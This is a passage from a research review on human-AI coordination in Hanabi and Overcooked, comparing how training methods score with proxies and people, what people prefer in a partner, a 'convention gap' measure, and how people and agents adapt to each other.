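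The clone may have learned useful play despite its own score of 2.12. A team scores zero when it loses all its lives, so a few serious errors per game can give an agent a very low average even if most of its moves are sensible. As a training partner, the same clone helped produce an agent that averaged 19.41.

Fictitious Co-Play did not make up for the lack of human data. Dizdarević and colleagues trained 36 self-play agents and kept four checkpoints of each, which gave 144 training partners. The resulting agent scored 3.85 points more than ordinary self-play but 7.03 less than Off-Belief Learning. They trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent and one self-play agent, so part of the difference between those two may be luck.

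The lead of Off-Belief Learning over the best response to the small clone is also uncertain. Level 4 scored 21.04 with the proxies in 2025 but 19.70 in Chirra and colleagues' comparison. This 1.34-point difference is almost as large as its 1.63-point lead in the challenge. The proxies' average score with copies of themselves also changed, from 22.76 to 23.80, so the two studies can't have measured everything in the same way. Chirra and colleagues averaged over four trained Off-Belief Learning agents, which may explain part of the change in that method's score but not the change in the proxies' scores with their copies. The two studies' scores should therefore not be combined in one ranking.

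The hybrid, which needs a written convention instead of recorded games, scored 2.05 points more with the proxies than Off-Belief Learning did in the same study. Some of that lead may come from what the language model had already learned about H-Group's system.

### A different ranking with three players

The ranking of the methods changes considerably with three players. DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, scored highest, although it had scored zero in at least half of its two-player games, even with the Level 1 conventions. Self-play with a KL penalty moved ahead of the best response to a clone, and Other-Play moved ahead of Fictitious Co-Play.

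DeepSeek-R1's lead is weak evidence that language models had an advantage, because it scored only 0.59 points more than self-play with a KL penalty and played 100 games while the other agents played 1,000. The published three-player prompt also swapped the starting supplies, listing three hint tokens and eight lives instead of the reverse. Later lines gave the correct limits, so the effect on the model's play is hard to judge.

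The three-player test also differs from the two-player test in that an entrant's agent can occupy two of the three seats, so the score depends partly on how well the agent plays with its own copy. The three-player proxies started from much weaker clones, which averaged only about 5 and 7 points with their own copies. Self-play with the KL penalty added about 14 to 16 points, compared with 3 or 4 for the two-player proxies. The final three-player proxies predicted about 44% of people's moves, so an agent that plays well with them is less certain to play well with people.

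Dizdarević and colleagues had no Off-Belief Learning agent trained for three-player games, so the method's success in the challenge without human data was shown only in two-player games.

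## Scores, preferences and adaptation when the partner is a person

Tests with bots and human proxies can show how an agent scores with an unfamiliar partner. Unlike these programs, people form opinions of the agent and get to know it over several games, so its results with programs may not predict how well it plays with people or whether they want to play with it again.

### Similar scores, a clear preference

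*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two agents as partners for people. One was SmartBot, the hand-written program whose rules include common human conventions. The other was trained with Other-Play and also learned to predict whether its cards were playable. The researchers expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because Other-Play is meant to help agents play well with unfamiliar partners from the first game.

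Twenty-nine adults each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. They didn't know which agent was which, and the order varied. After each game they rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

The scores did not differ significantly between agents (p = 0.71), but people favoured SmartBot over the Other-Play agent on seven of the eight direct comparisons. They preferred playing with SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and had a better grasp of the game. Opinion was split only on which agent took more mental effort, and some people found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up trying to coordinate with it. One complained after it ignored several hints: "I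 gave him information and he just throws it away."

The dislike came mainly from experienced players. The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced gave the Other-Play agent much lower marks for teamwork and comfort than the other ten did, while both groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is something an unpredictable partner prevents. They also report that experience was significantly correlated with higher scores when people played with SmartBot but not with the Other-Play agent, but the two correlations (0.25 and 0.19) are so close that this difference could easily be chance.

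Other-Play also assumes that the partner has trained to play with strangers. But Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss what went wrong afterwards, and the experiment didn't allow them to do either.

### Which properties predict a preference

Developers can't ask people to rate an agent after every change, so it would be useful to predict people's ratings from games between agents. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for measurements that could do this. They had a large set of Hanabi agents play with one another, then chose eight for a study with 241 people. The eight included SmartBot, an Other-Play agent, three levels of Off-Belief Learning and a bot that moves at random. Each person played four games with each of two agents, the first of which was for practice, and answered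 questions that gave a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

The table shows how some of the measurements correlated with that rating, leaving out the random bot.

| Measurement | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How closely one player's action is tied to the partner's next action | 0.33 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Score with agents from other runs of the same method | 0.23 |
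| Score with the human partner | 0.20 |
| Score with its own copies | 0.17 |
| Score with agents built by other methods | 0.05 |
| How often it discards a card that it knows is playable | −0.20 |

People's scores with an agent explained only about 4% of the variation in their ratings, although their pay depended on those scores. An agent's scores with partners built by other methods did not predict its ratings at all. The Other-Play agent scored best of the eight with those partners but received one of the lower ratings, so even a broad test among programs can be a poor guide to what people want.

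The stronger correlations should be treated with caution because they rest on at most seven agents, however many people rated them. Every measurement except the score with the human partner has only one value per agent. The correlation for scores between runs of the same method rests on only five agents, because hand-written bots have no separate training runs. Siu and colleagues also calculate that discarding a known playable card one percentage point more often would lower the rating by 9 points. This extrapolates beyond the data, since the seven agents' rates differed by only half a percentage point, and it relies on a correlation between agents that also differed in many other ways.

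Clicks on a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" give more direct evidence of what annoys people. In 43% of the cases where people clicked it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent already showed that the card wouldn't fit. In 13% of the cases where they clicked it after a discard, that information showed that the discarded card was playable. Both kinds of move are rare when the agents play with each other, at around 1% of actions or less. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that look like mistakes, or explaining such moves to people in advance. Avoiding them could lower the score when an odd move is the best one.

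Off-Belief Learning agents received some of the highest ratings, so people don't object to agents just because they are learned. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings, unlike in the 2021 study. This is likely because the second study recruited from a general university pool and so probably had fewer expert players. The less experienced players in 2021 had also rated the two agents about equally.

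### The convention gap

Ratings show whether people feel that a partner understands them. A different measure uses the game record to estimate how much players rely on meanings that the hints don't state. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, define it as

convention gap = average literal failure probability − observed failure rate.

The literal failure probability is the chance that a card won't fit, calculated only from what the hints state and which cards the player can see. Suppose hints have established that your card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. Apart from the stacks, you can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3. Counting the copies that remain gives:

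| Possible card | Red 2 | Red 3 | Red 4 | Red 5 | Blue 2 | Blue 3 | Blue 4 | Blue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies you can't see | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Would it fit? | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

If no hints constrain your other cards, all eight unseen copies are equally likely. Three of them would fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 100 such plays and ten failed, the gap between the literal probability and the actual failure rate would be 52.5 percentage points.

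The gap averages zero over many games if the deck is properly shuffled, the player uses only what has happened in the game, and the partner would have acted the same way whichever of the possible hands the player held. Under these conditions, the partner's choices are no evidence for one hand over another, so the literal probability is correct. Fukushima and colleagues proved this and checked it with simulated partners built to meet the conditions. The gap was −0.01 points over about 2 million plays.

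They then applied the measure to recorded and simulated games:

| Players | Literal failure probability | Observed failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Two rule-based AIs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The human pairs also seem to have used this extra information when choosing which card to play. If they had always played the card that was safest on the literal evidence, 15.6% of plays would have failed, about three times the actual rate.

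The rule-based AIs' near-zero gap is mostly due to their caution and is not evidence that their partners' hints were uninformative. In 82% of their plays, the card was certain to fit, so both terms in the formula had to be zero.

### Hints that match what people expect

The games with AI partners came from a 2017 experiment in which 228 people played with one of three agents, chosen at random for each game. Outer gave hints that contained information its partner lacked. Intentional chose each hint according to what it wanted the person to do next. Full did the same, and also treated the person's hints as requests to play or discard. The first three columns describe the people's plays, and the last gives the average score, with games in which the team lost all its lives counted as zero.

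| AI partner | Literal failure probability | Observed failures | Gap in points | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.2 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 12.1 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 2.9 |

People took similar risks, judged by the literal evidence, with all three agents but failed about twice as often with Outer. Differences between the people who played with each agent do not fully explain this, since all 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

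Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's whole hand than the other agents' hints. People played a card straight after 56% to 60% of hints, whichever agent gave them. About 8% of those plays failed after a hint from Full or Intentional, and 31% failed after a hint from Outer. People apparently read a hint as a request to play, whether or not the agent had chosen it for that purpose. Intentional and Full suited that habit without training on human games because their programmer had built it into their rules.

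Such hints may also make an agent seem more human. Fukushima and colleagues cite a study with 246 completed surveys in which 41% of people thought an agent that reasoned about implied meaning was human, compared with 24% for an agent that didn't.

A larger gap doesn't mean better play, though. People had the largest gap with Full but scored considerably more with Intentional. Full played cards based on uncertain readings of people's hints, and 15% of its own plays failed, while Intentional almost never played an uncertain card. Teams with Full lost all their lives in 61% of games, compared with 26% for teams with Intentional.

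Nor is a large gap unique to people. Between copies of Off-Belief Learning agents, it rose with each level:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | +1.6 | +12.4 | +16.9 | +19.9 | +21.7 |

Level 5 comes close to human pairs. But the gap doesn't show which meanings the players share, and the level 4 agents scored only about 5 points with Will-Hanabi, the bot that follows a human convention. A developer who wants to use the gap to test compatibility therefore has to measure it in games with people.

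Even then, we can't tell from the gap what caused it. It could come from an agreed convention, from a partner who simply hints at playable cards, or from a player who has learned one partner's habits. A simple bot that always played the newest card its partner had just hinted at had a gap of +15.5 points with a partner that favoured playable cards. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. When a level 1 agent played with a level 5 agent, its gap was +0.1 points overall but −19.5 on cards that no hint had pointed to.

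The difference between +26.2 and +16.4 doesn't measure what people lose by playing with an AI, either. The human pairs came from hanab.live, whose community publishes its conventions. The people with AI partners came from a separate experiment, and they might have had a smaller gap with human partners too.

### When people adapt to the agent

Carroll and colleagues thought that self-play agents did less badly with people than with a frozen clone because people adapted. They did not test this, but later studies found that people learn during a session. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, scores were significantly higher in the second set of games than in the first. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* also reports that people's Overcooked scores improved over successive games.

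This kind of learning favours agents with odd but consistent habits. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes an agent that always moved anticlockwise around one Overcooked layout. It did well with people, who could adjust to it, but worse with a varied set of artificial partners. The paper's own agent was more varied and less predictable, and people rated it slightly lower on that layout. Training an agent to handle many partners can therefore make it harder for a person to learn what it will do.

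An agent trained with a frozen clone has the opposite problem. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the clone never adapts, so the agent can't learn to take advantage of a partner who does. It may do extra work to accommodate a mistake that a person would have stopped making after two games.

Adaptation doesn't always raise the score. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, had people play 20 rounds of Overcooked in Cramped Room with another person or with a self-play agent. The 18 human pairs improved steadily. The 23 people with the agent did not improve significantly, although they changed how they played and gradually took over more of the deliveries. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent hid any improvement in its partner because it could do most of the work alone. The agent never changed, so it could not build a shared strategy with the person, as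 a human partner could.

If both sides adapt, they can get in each other's way, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. One of them has to keep its behavior steady long enough for the other to respond. In a kitchen, it may be reasonable to let the person adapt, because the agent's route is visible and a collision wastes only a second or two. The case for making the agent adapt is stronger in Hanabi, where a few mistakes end the game and a habit can go unnoticed for many turns.

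Research on people and agents learning together is still limited. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review that distinguishes one-way from two-way adaptation, includes a maze-game study with only two participants.

### Separating speed from convention

Some of a self-play agent's trouble with people in Overcooked may come from its speed rather than its conventions. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested this in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* by changing only an agent's speed. In one study, a self-play agent acted on every frame. In the other, the same policy waited between actions for intervals drawn from recordings of human pairs.

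The researchers divided the average score of the human-agent teams by that of the better unmixed team, either two people or two copies of the agent. A ratio above 1 would mean that the human-agent teams outscored both kinds of unmixed team.

| Agent's speed | People with the agent | Mixed team's score relative to the best unmixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 91 | 0.13 |
| Human pace | 85 | 0.75 |

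Part of this rise comes from a lower baseline, because slowing the agents also removed the advantage they had when playing with copies of themselves. Roessling and colleagues report ratios rather than raw scores, so it is unclear how much the mixed team itself improved.

How the players divided the work is better evidence that pace matters. With the fast agent, people did more than the agent at every stage. The slow agent put more of its effort into onions while people concentrated on plating and delivering soup, and the workload was more balanced.

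At human pace, pairs of people and pairs of agents scored about the same, but mixed teams scored a quarter less than the better of the two. Speed can't easily explain that remaining loss, but differences in convention or unfamiliar situations might. Gessler and colleagues found that agents from Carroll and colleagues' study could stop making progress in Cramped Room when a person left plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they had learned every step needed to make more soup.

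The study also doesn't fully separate the effect of speed from that of unfamiliarity, because the agent had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did. A fast agent trained with slow partners might have done much better. Roessling and colleagues suggest training with partners of different speeds, which would be cheaper than collecting human games.

### How long people play, and which people

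Research on AI advice gives another reason to let people practise with an agent before judging the team. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies in which people worked with AI output on tasks such as classifying images or predicting house prices. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. But only ten of the studies gave people the right answer after each case, and results in those were better by 0.34 standard deviations (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69).

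None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Most of the tasks also involve deciding whether to trust an answer, not coordinating actions with a partner. Overcooked and Hanabi already show players the results of their actions, although a failed play in Hanabi doesn't reveal what the partner meant. Only the reanalysis's general point that an average over a short session can hide learning is relevant to joint play.

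Many Overcooked studies give people little time to learn. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games of 2,400 steps, partly to see how teams adapt within a game. At that pace, the usual 400-step game lasts 40 seconds. A short game is a fair test of a first meeting, but it is weak evidence of how well an agent would work as a colleague or a household robot that the same person uses for months. Over that time, a predictable agent with strange habits might overtake one that made a better first impression, or small annoyances might lead people to stop using it.

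Paid participants are also often beginners. About half of those in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* described themselves as new to Overcooked, and 18% as new to video games. Their early improvement may come from learning the controls as much as from getting to know the agent. Comparing their progress with the progress of people paired with a human, as McDonald and Gonzalez did, helps separate the two.

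Online participants may not pay attention, and the rules for excluding them can affect the results. Roessling and colleagues removed 45% of the people recruited for human pairs, but only 10% of those who played with the fast agent and 22% of those who played with the slow one. The difference is partly because removing one person from a pair also removes the partner, but the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

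Designing an agent for beginners looks easier in one respect, because beginners have few conventions for it to violate. In the piKL3 experiment, beginners scored more with either agent than with a human expert, while experts did far better with other experts. An agent tested only with beginners could therefore appear highly compatible and still fail with an established group.

People in even a small group can follow different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested Overcooked agents with 25 people and classified how each person mostly played. Twenty followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found, three followed a second and two a third. An agent that could play only the first convention would suit most of these people but be a poor partner for a fifth of them, and an average score could easily hide this. The classification was based on games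 with the agents, so some of the 20 may have been adapting to their partner.

A few enthusiasts can also dominate a sample. In the Hanabi games with AI partners that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, the median participant played two games, while two people made 53% of human plays, which probably means hundreds of games each. Giving every participant equal weight narrows the gap from 16.4 to 14.6 points. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether the agent will mostly play with newcomers or regular players.
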